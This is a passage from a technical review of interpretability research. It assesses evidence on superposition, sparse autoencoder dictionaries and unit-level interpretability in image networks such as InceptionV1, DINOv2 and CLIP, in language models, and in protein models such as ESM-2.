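SDXL Turbo is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional design that shrinks an image and then enlarges it. But Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the changes made by the U-Net's transformer blocks, not on the outputs of its convolutions. Their result is therefore good evidence that dictionaries work on images, but weaker evidence that they work on convolutional layers.

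### Rereading the famous polysemantic channels

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was among the researchers who first presented that evidence, and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

One famous channel in a late layer responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks it detects sharp shapes that spread out in a V. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate the channel, and rounded shapes suppress it. Predictions about other images based on this description held, which is evidence that it isn't just vague enough to fit almost any two things.

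The second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog channels, apparently so that later layers could retrieve it. Cammarata now reports that no later channel reads that combination. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the "dog" channels detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, and that they looked like dog detectors partly because the training images contain so many dogs.

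Cammarata also tested whether InceptionV1's architecture made its channels hard to interpret. Almost none of the channels in its last layer were interpretable. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design changes meant to help deep networks learn, 99–100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections. If the result holds up, the rarity of what late InceptionV1 layers detect can't fully explain why they are hard to interpret, because the newer network learned from the same images.

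### What happens when channels run short

Cammarata proposes, as an alternative to superposition, that each unit covers a broader category when a network has too few units. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single unit covered many kinds of car in the small versions, while different units covered different kinds in the large ones.

Cammarata cut mixed3b, the layer containing Gorton's curve detectors, from 480 channels to 10 and retrained InceptionV1 from scratch. According to 高, one channel for curves and rings replaced ten separate detectors for different angles, and two other channels covered round shapes. None of the 10 channels became an arbitrary mixture of features.

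This challenges the theory less than it appears to. Curves and edges are common in photographs, and common features also got their own units in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. With 10 dimensions, two active features would typically cause interference of √(2/10), or 0.45, which is a large penalty for sharing dimensions. Most features in the toy models were also independent, so grouping them into a broader category would have gained nothing. Features that always occurred together were the exception, and they merged when there were too few dimensions, much as Cammarata's cars and curves did.

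The two accounts differ most for rare, unrelated features, so squeezing a late layer, where channels detect particular objects, would be a better test than squeezing mixed3b. The comparison of networks of different sizes is partly such a test, and its results favour Cammarata's account.

Cammarata's account also bears on the missing curve detectors. If a channel covers a broad range of orientations when space is short, an atom that covers a narrower range divides orientations more finely than the network does. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises another of the essay's findings, that SAEs mostly returned copies of existing units. SAE atoms also reportedly responded several times more broadly than the original units did. If so, the atoms that were not copies were often less specific than the network's own units, the opposite of what Gorton found for curves and fur. The two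 results come from different SAEs, which may explain the conflict.

### Units in language models

Researchers usually contrasted clean units in vision models, such as curve detectors, with messy ones in language models. The contrast rested on results such as those of Bricken and colleagues, who scored units in a one-layer transformer on a 14-point scale. The median unit got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of units in a language model, even by its most generous measure.

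Cammarata now gives very different figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model. A unit in this model can have a positive or a negative activation, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These estimates depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one function. For example, one unit activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for related topics such as steam engines and sea voyages in general. Counting the poles separately also makes the units look cleaner than counting both signs together.

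DeepTech深科技 describes a test on 200 random units in which an AI agent used the explanations to write new examples. Of those meant to activate a unit, 76% did so strongly, compared with 11% of counterexamples with similar meanings. This demanding comparison supports the claim that the explanations capture something specific, but it can't show that they are complete.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, made more detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-unit activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a description of a unit, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the unit, though the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to rule out for a unit with a rare topic. In another test, they replaced a unit's strong activations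 with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the unit, so the descriptions captured much of what the model used.

### Two concepts at once

We learn little about what a unit does next from a description of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines the effect of a unit's output. Each unit in a feed-forward layer multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If two unrelated features shared a unit, they would also share its output vector, so the unit would add something for the second feature whenever the first was active.

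Shone and Dunlap translated the output vectors into words and found mixtures of two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B illustrates why earlier studies could reach the opposite conclusion. It is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the name "John".

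The result is strong evidence that units' outputs are not arbitrary mixtures of concepts, at least for concepts that can be translated into words. It doesn't show that each fact depends on a single unit. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, although those units generally represented related concepts. In their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steering models with units worked about as well as trained methods.

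### How many units are active

Earlier in 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) had found that feed-forward units were as sparse a set of features as SAE atoms. This matters to the comparison because one of the main reasons for using a dictionary is that it is supposed to be sparser than the network's own coordinates.

The main challenge came from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many units each of 23 open models needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, or about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

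The sparsity assumption concerns the proportion of features in use, so the falling share of active features supports it. The rising number of active features makes it harder in practice to follow a computation unit by unit. An SAE with a few hundred active atoms gives a much shorter description but usually loses more of the model's performance, so a fair comparison would hold that loss equal.

According to the same post, units in mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because a router sorts the tokens before the units receive them. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the units look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet tested this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. With the shared expert included, that model kept about 18% of its active units under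 the original rule, rather than 7.8%.

### Clean units and a crowded stream

Much of the dispute comes from using "superposition" both for unrelated concepts sharing a unit and for a layer holding more features than it has dimensions. Cammarata argues against the first, but the second could still be true of the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the stream but not in the feed-forward units, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise and because compression is much more necessary in the stream.

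The sizes of real models support the second reason. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million feed-forward units, all writing to a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions. If only one unit in fifty wrote a distinct feature, there would still be about five features per dimension. These features would not all be present at the same layer, but they could easily overlap heavily in the stream even if every unit were perfectly clean.

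InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so its layers can store information only in their channels. ConvNeXt has a residual stream, and its residual connections may have made the units cleaner by moving the overlap into the stream. Comparing dictionaries for ConvNeXt's stream with its units, and with an untrained copy, would help show whether the overlap was moved or removed.

The contrast between easily interpreted units in vision models and hard-to-interpret units in language models no longer holds in its old form. By Cammarata's count, units in a recent language model are far easier to interpret than those in the last layer of InceptionV1, and units in a newer image network are easier still. Architecture seems to matter more than whether the data are images or text. But the tools and the standards for an acceptable explanation also changed between 2023 and 2026, and nobody has yet scored old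 and new networks of both kinds with the same procedure.

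## The geometry of features in image transformers

Image transformers have the residual stream that InceptionV1 lacks, so their features could overlap heavily even if every feed-forward unit responded to only one feature. The most detailed evidence comes from DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled photographs that supplies image features for many other systems. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a large dictionary on DINOv2 under the usual assumptions of sparse dictionary learning, then checked whether its atoms behaved as those assumptions predict.

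### A dictionary for DINOv2

The version studied represents each image with 256 patch tokens, one token for the whole image and four register tokens, which give the model spare room for global information. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers. The dictionary has 32,000 atoms, about 42 per dimension, and explained more than 88% of the variance with eight active atoms per token.

To find out which atoms matter for a task, Fel, Wang and colleagues trained linear probes for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. A linear probe's output is a sum of contributions from the atoms, so they ranked atoms by each one's average strength times its dot product with the probe's weights. Classification used the widest range of atoms. For outlining objects, the 50 most important atoms all followed edges and contours. The atoms for depth fell into three groups, which responded to perspective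 lines, shadows and changes in texture. Hundreds of atoms were active only on the registers and tracked properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

For several object classes, one of the three most important atoms was an "elsewhere" atom, active over most of the image but not on the object. Fel, Wang and colleagues tested what these atoms depended on by covering random parts of an image thousands of times and recording the atom's activation. The object mattered most, and the atom became inactive when the object was gone. For rabbits, the atom therefore means roughly "there is a rabbit in this image, but not here". A map of where the atom is active would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

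The limit of eight active atoms could explain part of this pattern. If every patch carries a direction for "this image contains a rabbit", the SAE could build that direction into its atoms for ears and fur on the rabbit's own patches, which would save one active atom. The general atom would then be active only on patches outside the rabbit, even though DINOv2 carries the direction on every patch. The masking test shows that the atom depends on the object, but this result is consistent with both explanations.

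### Overlapping, opposite and always-active atoms

Some of the geometry fits the standard picture. Atoms are spread over many units. Their scores are only slightly above 0.20, where a random direction scores about 0.20 and a single unit scores 1. This is weak evidence for superposition because there is no particular reason to expect features in a residual stream to line up with its coordinates.

The overlaps between atoms fit the assumption of near-orthogonality less well. Fel, Wang and colleagues compared them with the overlaps in two baselines, a set of random directions and a nearly optimal arrangement. The largest overlap in the nearly optimal arrangement was 0.066, while the largest expected among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.22. The learned atoms had more large overlaps than either baseline, and training had moved them away from the near-orthogonal arrangement.

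Some atoms pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts or for vertical and horizontal lines. One such pair is enough to bring coherence close to 1, but this is not much of a problem for the theory. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues also gave opposite directions to features that never occur together, and an SAE whose strengths can't be negative needs two atoms to represent both ends of an axis.

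Three atoms were weakly active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. They are an exception to sparsity, since every patch has a position. A linear classifier could recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly in early layers, but by the last layers this information had shrunk to roughly a plane. Covering a plane takes at least three atoms with non-negative strengths, so the three atoms may together represent one two-dimensional feature.

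Fel, Wang and colleagues also found that the 100 most important atoms for each task overlapped more with one another than random sets of atoms did, and concluded that tasks use their own small subspaces. The comparison is not quite fair, because they selected the atoms partly for pointing along the same probe weights, and vectors that all point partly in one direction will overlap more than average. Atoms that were often active together were only slightly more similar in direction (a correlation of 0.28), and they note that reconstruction alone might produce a positive correlation.

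### What the SAE contributes

The dictionary was set to use eight active atoms per token, so that number doesn't show whether DINOv2 represents eight properties of a patch or, say, eighty. Plotting explained variance against the number of active atoms would be more informative, especially alongside the same plot for noise with the same covariance.

The atoms were also restricted. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, had designed this kind of SAE because ordinary ones gave different atoms in different runs. In an archetypal SAE, each atom d is a weighted average of real activations a:

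dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The DINOv2 dictionary used 128,000 cluster centres in place of all the activations. A relaxed version of the design, which lets atoms move slightly outside the hull, reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs.

The restriction keeps atoms close to activations the network computes, but it could raise coherence. Averaging many activations that share a feature preserves that feature and cancels most of the rest. Whatever nearly all the activations have in common doesn't cancel and ends up in every atom. If this shared part is as long as the distinctive part, two atoms with perpendicular distinctive parts have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

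This can't be the whole explanation, because the nearly opposite vectors in the opposite pairs can't both contain a large shared part. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest another cause. DINOv2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE reduces its squared error most by placing many atoms where the variance is high. The crowding would then reflect the SAE's objective as well as the network. Training an ordinary SAE on the same layer, and an archetypal one on noise with the same covariance, would help separate these causes.

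### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Fel, Wang and colleagues propose an alternative they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It replaces directions with archetypes, which are landmark points such as a typical rabbit among animals or brown among colours. The archetypes come in groups, and a token is

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 within each active group i.

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j of group i, and only a few groups are active. A patch of rabbit fur might combine mixtures of animal, position and depth archetypes. The mixtures of three archetypes fill a triangle. Adding a second group with two archetypes slides the triangle along a line segment, which usually gives a prism. This operation is a Minkowski sum.

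Under this hypothesis, as in the standard picture, a token is a sum of fixed vectors with non-negative strengths, so the archetypes form a dictionary. But the strengths within a group must add up to one, so no feature's strength can exceed one. An edit that pushes a token past an archetype moves it outside the region the network uses, which could explain why edits along SAE directions often stop working at high strengths.

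If the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer aren't always enough to identify the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, can be written as the sum of three line segments or of two triangles. No dictionary method could determine from the hexagon alone which description the network used. Fel, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also using attention weights and activations from earlier layers.

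### The derivation from attention

The main argument for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. An attention head computes a weight for every token in the image, using a function (softmax) that makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. It then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors:

y = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, with αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1.

Each head's output lies in the convex hull of its value vectors. A linear map turns this hull into another convex hull, and the layer adds the results from all its heads. The layer's output therefore lies in the Minkowski sum of the mapped hulls, one per head.

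This derivation is correct but doesn't fully support the hypothesis. The value vectors are computed from the image, so each image has its own set of polytopes, whereas under the hypothesis a layer has the same archetypes for all images. The derivation also doesn't cover the rest of the residual stream, which includes the output of the feed-forward layers and of all earlier computation.

Fel, Wang and colleagues also prove that attention can reach every point of the Minkowski sum if a head can produce any pattern of attention scores. A head in this version of DINOv2 can't, because it computes scores for 261 tokens from a query of 64 numbers, so the scores can vary in at most 64 independent ways. For this model, the proof therefore shows only that outputs lie inside the sum.

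### Three preliminary tests

Fel, Wang and colleagues offer three observations on DINOv2 that they describe as compatible with the hypothesis, not as proof of it. In one, they moved in a straight line from one token's vector to another's and found that the line quickly left the region where real tokens lie. Paths that went from token to neighbouring token stayed close to that region, but these paths pass through real tokens by construction. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so if tokens filled a single such sum, straight lines between them would stay inside it. The result therefore fits only the version of the hypothesis in which different tokens use different groups.

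The second observation is that ten archetypes, fitted to the tokens of one image at a time, reconstructed those tokens with less error than the SAE. This compares ten points chosen for a particular image with a dictionary that serves all images. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, and principal component analysis gives the best possible reconstruction in nine dimensions, so it would do at least as well. The result mainly confirms that the tokens of one image lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

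When Fel, Wang and colleagues coloured patches by their first three principal components, the colours changed smoothly and followed the outlines of objects, even with position information removed. Neighbouring patches therefore differ gradually along directions related to content.

For the third test, they sorted the archetypes by which ones were active together and found distinct groups, as the hypothesis predicts. But sorting a matrix by similarity tends to bring out blocks, and the same analysis of the SAE's atoms had shown no clear groups. Comparing the result with one from shuffled archetype strengths would make it more convincing.

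### Networks without attention

If the geometry comes from attention, convolutional networks should lack it. A convolution also sums contributions from several positions, but its weights are fixed, can be negative and don't add up to one. Average pooling does produce convex mixtures, but always with the same weights. The paper cites work showing that ReLU networks divide their inputs into convex regions, but those regions are often unbounded and don't imply that activations are sums of mixtures.

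Recurrent networks differ in whether they restrict the weights used to combine content. The gated units that Csordás and colleagues studied blend old and new content with weights that add up to one, separately for each unit. Simple linear attention has no such restriction, and its weights can be negative because each is the product of a query and a stored address. Language transformers use the same softmax attention as DINOv2, so if attention is the cause, the hypothesis should apply to them too.

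The geometry may instead come from how DINOv2 was trained. The model learned partly by matching images and hidden patches to two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes, with weights that add up to one. Fel, Wang and colleagues say this favours tokens that mix landmarks. If so, a convolutional network trained the same way could have the same geometry, while an image transformer trained on labels might not. Telling the two explanations apart would require studying models other than DINOv2.

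In one of the broader comparisons, Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained several kinds of dictionary on three image transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and one trained on labels) and on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without attention. In all four, SAEs reconstructed activations better than older dictionary methods did at the same sparsity. This shows that SAEs work about as usual on a convolutional network with a residual stream, but not whether its features have the same geometry as a transformer's.

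### Removing one atom at a time

Archetypal SAEs restrict where atoms can lie. The matching-pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues instead changes how the encoder handles overlapping atoms, by picking one atom at a time.

For example, the atoms a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If an activation equals a, its dot products with a and b are 1 and 0.8. An encoder that uses these dot products as strengths would activate both atoms and reconstruct (1.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). Matching pursuit selects a at strength 1 and subtracts it, which leaves a residual of zero, so b stays inactive.

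After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just removed and never grows, so the next atom has to capture something new. On images of digits, the atoms chosen early looked like whole digits, and those chosen later looked like individual pen strokes. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper by the same team, calls the underlying assumption conditional orthogonality, meaning that an atom needs to be nearly perpendicular to what the SAE has already removed, but not to every other atom. This suits a hierarchy in which "animal" comes first and "rabbit" then adds detail.

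Matching pursuit is greedy and never revises a choice. If an activation is the sum of two unit-length features, a and b, whose dot product is 0.8, then its dot product with each is 1.8. Matching pursuit gives one feature a strength of 1.8 and the other only 0.36, although both have a true strength of 1. *From Flat to Hierarchical* warns that the method may work poorly on features without a hierarchy and may be brittle under extreme noise. An early "coarse" atom can therefore be a real general feature or a blend of several features that the encoder happened to pick first.

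### Twenty-seven dictionaries

Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE on patches from three image transformers and three datasets. The models were a smaller DINOv2 with 384 dimensions, a classifier called ViT with 768, and SigLIP, which also has 768 and learned from captioned images. Every dictionary had 12,288 atoms. The last column of the table gives their score for how well descriptions of the atoms predicted activations.

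| SAE type | Share of atoms active | Active atoms per patch | Variance explained | Coherence | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50% | About 6,150 | 93–99% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | About 2,450 | 90–99% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 100 | 89–99% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

At first sight, the sparsest codes have very coherent dictionaries, and none of the near-orthogonal dictionaries has sparse codes. This would contradict the standard picture, which requires sparse codes and a near-orthogonal dictionary together.

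But the training settings largely determined the sparsity. Chiaburu and colleagues set TopK to keep 20% of atoms active and ran matching pursuit for 100 steps. In the ReLU version, they used a very weak L1 penalty and batch normalisation, which by default centres each atom's input on zero, so ReLU lets roughly half the values through. Only matching pursuit used fewer active atoms per patch than the activations have dimensions. The ReLU and TopK versions used more, so their good reconstruction is little evidence that the features are sparse.

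The low coherence of the ReLU dictionaries is also suspect. It was 0.3146 for DINOv2 on all three datasets, and 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP on all three. Training on such different activations should not give the same figure to four decimal places. The expected largest overlap among 12,288 random directions is about 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.20 in 768. The figures most likely come from the atoms' random starting directions, at least for the pair with the largest overlap, so they are not evidence that image transformers have near-orthogonal features.

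Training raised coherence well above the random level for TopK and matching pursuit, even though their atoms were not restricted to a convex hull. This makes it less likely that the hull alone produced the overlaps in the larger DINOv2 dictionary. However, a coherence of 1.00 could mean that only two atoms are duplicates and all the others are far apart.

Sparser codes were strongly correlated with higher coherence across the 27 dictionaries, and few other pairs of metrics were strongly correlated. However, the 27 points are not independent. Sparsity takes only three distinct values, one for each type of SAE, so any correlation with it mostly reflects differences between three training recipes.

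Matching pursuit had the highest average interpretability score and TopK the lowest, although both had high coherence. On DINOv2's final layer, the ReLU atoms scored 0.35 for photographs of birds, compared with 0.28 for the network's own units, which is a modest advantage for a dictionary with 32 times as many elements.

Only limited human evidence supports the score. Sixteen people worked out what two atoms responded to, one for branches and the other for water, and then predicted their activation on new images. Their per-image scores correlated with the language model's at r = 0.62, but with only 14 usable images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the language model's average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the model does use the captions' content. It is still unclear whether it ranks atoms across all 27 dictionaries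 as people would.

### CLIP and what its atoms can change

The most favourable results come from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on its whole-image vectors with at most 20 active atoms on average. They scored each atom by how similar its activating images are:

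MS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ, summed over all pairs of different images n and m.

Here a is the atom's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s is the similarity of the two images according to DINOv2. To check the score, they showed people two sets of images and asked which set was more clearly about one thing. Over 1,000 questions and 71 participants, people agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two sets had nearly equal scores and 94% when the scores were far apart. This is much stronger human evidence than Chiaburu and colleagues had, though for a simpler judgement.

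The best single unit in CLIP scored 0.01 in every layer tested. When the dictionary had no more atoms than the layer has dimensions, the best atom scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in most settings, and with 64 times as many atoms it scored 1.00. The gain without extra atoms is not evidence of superposition, since it could come from rotating the coordinates or from making activations sparse. The perfect scores should also be interpreted carefully, because an atom that responds to just two nearly identical photographs would get one.

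Chiaburu and colleagues used the same score and got almost the opposite result. Their atoms scored between 0.0004 and 0.106, and DINOv2's own units scored slightly higher. The scaling of the score probably explains much of the difference. The formula above divides by the number of image pairs, so an atom that is fully active on 1% of images can't score more than 0.0001, however similar those images are. A score of 1.00 on varied photographs would then be impossible, so Pach and colleagues presumably divided by the total weight of the pairs instead. The formula as written gives higher scores to units that are active on more images, which are the less sparse ones.

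Pach and colleagues also tested whether changing an atom changes the answers of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images by passing CLIP's patch vectors to a language model. They set one atom to a chosen strength on every patch, rebuilt the vectors and left the language model unchanged. LLaVA's answers then mentioned the atom's concept even when the image didn't contain it, or omitted the concept even when the image did. The language model must therefore respond to the atoms' directions, but this doesn't show that CLIP needs the atoms in its ordinary computation.

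In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) trained one SAE on CLIP's patch vectors and another on its whole-image vectors. They then learned a sparse set of non-negative links that predict whole-image atoms from patch atoms. For 11 categories, such as birds, they picked the best-matching atoms and tested whether the links connected each category to its annotated parts. The learned links had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for links based on how often atoms occurred together.

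The test is small. The reported figures are consistent with a total of 40 correct links, of which the learned method found about 36 and the simpler one 25. With TopK instead of BatchTopK, the gap was smaller, with the learned method scoring 0.75 and the simpler one 0.70. Still, a weighted sum of parts recovered most of the known relations between parts and wholes, which suggests that much of this structure is linear when a dictionary covers both parts and wholes.

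In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) studied a version of CLIP for chest X-rays with a convolutional image encoder. They placed two X-rays in opposite corners of a blank canvas and compared the resulting vector with the best weighted sum of the two separate vectors. The cosine similarity averaged 0.97 over 100,000 pairs, which they took as support for linear features. But convolutional encoders normally average over all positions near the end, so an image made of two parts should give roughly the average of their vectors whether or not the features are linear. Different chest X-rays may also have similar vectors to begin with, which would raise the cosine similarity.

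The SAE had about 16 active atoms per image and explained 98% of the variance, although 30% of its atoms were never active. A medical language model wrote descriptions of atoms and of the network's own units, then used them to pick out matching images. Its accuracy exceeded 70% for 21 atoms with distinct descriptions but for only two units. There were 16 times as many candidate atoms as units, so the counts alone don't show an advantage for the atoms. However, the distribution of scores also favours the atoms, and shuffling the descriptions lowered accuracy. The convolutional encoder therefore also has directions that match medical findings better than its own units do.

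## Protein and genome models checked against biological annotations

A person or a language model interpreted most atoms in image networks by looking at what activated them. In biology, researchers can compare atoms with labels that curators made independently of the model being studied. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, marks which amino acids in a protein bind a metal, form a disulfide bond or belong to a known domain (a stretch of the chain that folds and works as a unit).

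However, the labels are incomplete. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found an atom for one site in a short motif called the Nudix box. It activated strongly on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, lists the motif for that protein, so the apparent error was a gap in Swiss-Prot's labels. Curators also assign many domain labels because a sequence resembles known examples. A match with such a label shows that a model groups similar sequences, but does not show that it represents what the domain does.

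### Scoring an atom against a label

To compare an atom with a label, Simon and Zou scale its activation to between 0 and 1 and treat it as active above a threshold. Precision is the share of active amino acids that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled amino acids on which the atom is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Calculating recall per amino acid works badly when a label covers many more amino acids than the atom is active on. One atom was active on exactly two amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else. Its precision was 1, but its recall was only 0.011 because the domains are long, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the atom is active anywhere in it, which raises this atom's F1 to 1.

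Counting recall per domain also makes some matches easier to get by chance. An atom that is active on scattered amino acids will hit nearly every long domain, so its recall approaches 1, while its precision equals the label's frequency π. Its F1 is then about

2π / (1 + π).

A feature that fires on every amino acid has an F1 score of only 0.02 for a label that covers 1% of them. If the label covers more than a third, the same feature scores above 0.5, the threshold that Simon and Zou use for a match. A fixed threshold is therefore a stricter test for rare labels than for very common ones.

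*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula as a baseline, because it is also the score of a detector that always predicts yes. The paper requires an atom to beat the baseline by 0.2. About a third of its antibodies use a gene segment called IGHJ4, so always predicting yes scores 0.51 for that segment, and the best atom's score of 0.75 is only 0.24 higher. For the rarer IGHJ3, the best atom scored 0.87 against a baseline of 0.16.

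Testing many pairs inflates the scores further. Simon and Zou tested 10,240 atoms against 433 labels, or 4.4 million pairs per layer, each with five possible thresholds. If unrelated pairs passed by chance one time in a million, each layer would still have about four false matches. They guarded against this by selecting pairs on 25,000 proteins and counting only those that also passed on another 25,000. But they divided the proteins at random, so close relatives could end up in both halves. An atom that tracks one well-represented family could then pass both tests on nearly the same evidence.

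### Atoms against coordinates in ESM-2

Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, six layers and 320 dimensions. It learns by predicting hidden amino acids from those on both sides. ESM-2 is a transformer, so results from it show what happens when the data change and the architecture stays the same.

They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the output of every layer, then did the same for a copy of ESM-2 after shuffling the values within each of its weight matrices. The table gives the highest figures for any layer.

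| Candidates | Number per layer | Number that matched a label | Share that matched | Different labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE atoms | 10,240 | 2,548 | 25% | 143 |
| ESM-2's own coordinates | 320 | 46 | 14% | 15 |
| SAE atoms, shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Atoms had 2,548 matches and coordinates had 46, mostly because there were many more atoms. The match rate for atoms was less than twice the rate for coordinates. The number of different labels matched is better evidence, since splitting one label among many atoms can't raise it. Atoms matched 143 different labels, compared with 15 for coordinates.

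The comparison can't establish superposition, though Simon and Zou call the difference strong evidence of it. They use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream, which needn't be meaningful. A network could store 143 features along 143 perpendicular directions in 320 dimensions and still have few coordinates that match a label. They also tested only high values of each coordinate, whereas Cammarata found that the positive and negative activations of a unit often have separate functions. Scoring a dictionary with at most 320 atoms would show how much of the gain depends on having more atoms than dimensions.

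The control with shuffled weights is more convincing. Heap and colleagues could barely distinguish trained language models from randomised ones by how well descriptions fitted the models' atoms. Here the shuffled network had no matches with biological labels, although hundreds of its atoms responded to individual types of amino acid. This difference probably arises partly because a language model has tens of thousands of tokens, many of them meaningful words, while proteins have only 20 common amino acids. Identifying an amino acid therefore gives almost no information about whether it lies in a kinase or a zinc finger. Matching those labels requires combining information from many positions, which ESM-2 had to learn to do.

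The control doesn't show whether the matches also depend on training the dictionary. Testing this would require a frozen random dictionary on the trained ESM-2, like those of Korznikov and colleagues.

Fewer than 20% of atoms across the layers had a matching label. To interpret the rest, Simon and Zou had a language model describe 1,200 atoms based on example proteins, then use each description to predict the atom's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. The model was also given each protein's name, family and recorded functions, so a description could lead to accurate predictions by naming the right family without identifying what in the sequence activates the atom.

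Related atoms in the dictionary have similar directions, as Fel and colleagues also found in DINOv2. One cluster contained three atoms for the barrel-shaped part of certain transport proteins in bacterial membranes. The first atom was almost perfectly specific to these proteins, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two also responded to other barrels and scored 0.79 and 0.61. Near-orthogonality therefore describes this part of the dictionary poorly.

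### Atoms for protein families

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. Many atoms activated strongly in only one family of related proteins. For example, one responded to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, but only weakly to similar helices elsewhere. Others were general, such as one that responded to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape.

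An atom counted as family-specific if its activation predicted membership of an InterPro family with an F1 above 0.7. The test proteins were grouped by similarity, at 30% shared sequence, to reduce the influence of close relatives. In SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 64 of them active at a time, family-specific atoms were most common in the early to middle layers.

Proteins are well suited to a sparse dictionary because each one belongs to very few of the thousands of known families. A feature that represents one family is therefore inactive on almost all inputs. This sparsity comes from evolution and would exist for any architecture trained on the same sequences.

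The SAE's settings also matter, since allowing fewer active atoms or enlarging the dictionary produced more family-specific atoms. When few atoms can be active, one for the whole protein family may be the most efficient way to reconstruct much of an activation. The proportion of family-specific atoms therefore doesn't measure how much ESM-2's own computation relies on protein families. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) also reported interpretable SAE features in ESM-2, so three groups have now found them, all in the same series of transformers.

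### Models that predict structure

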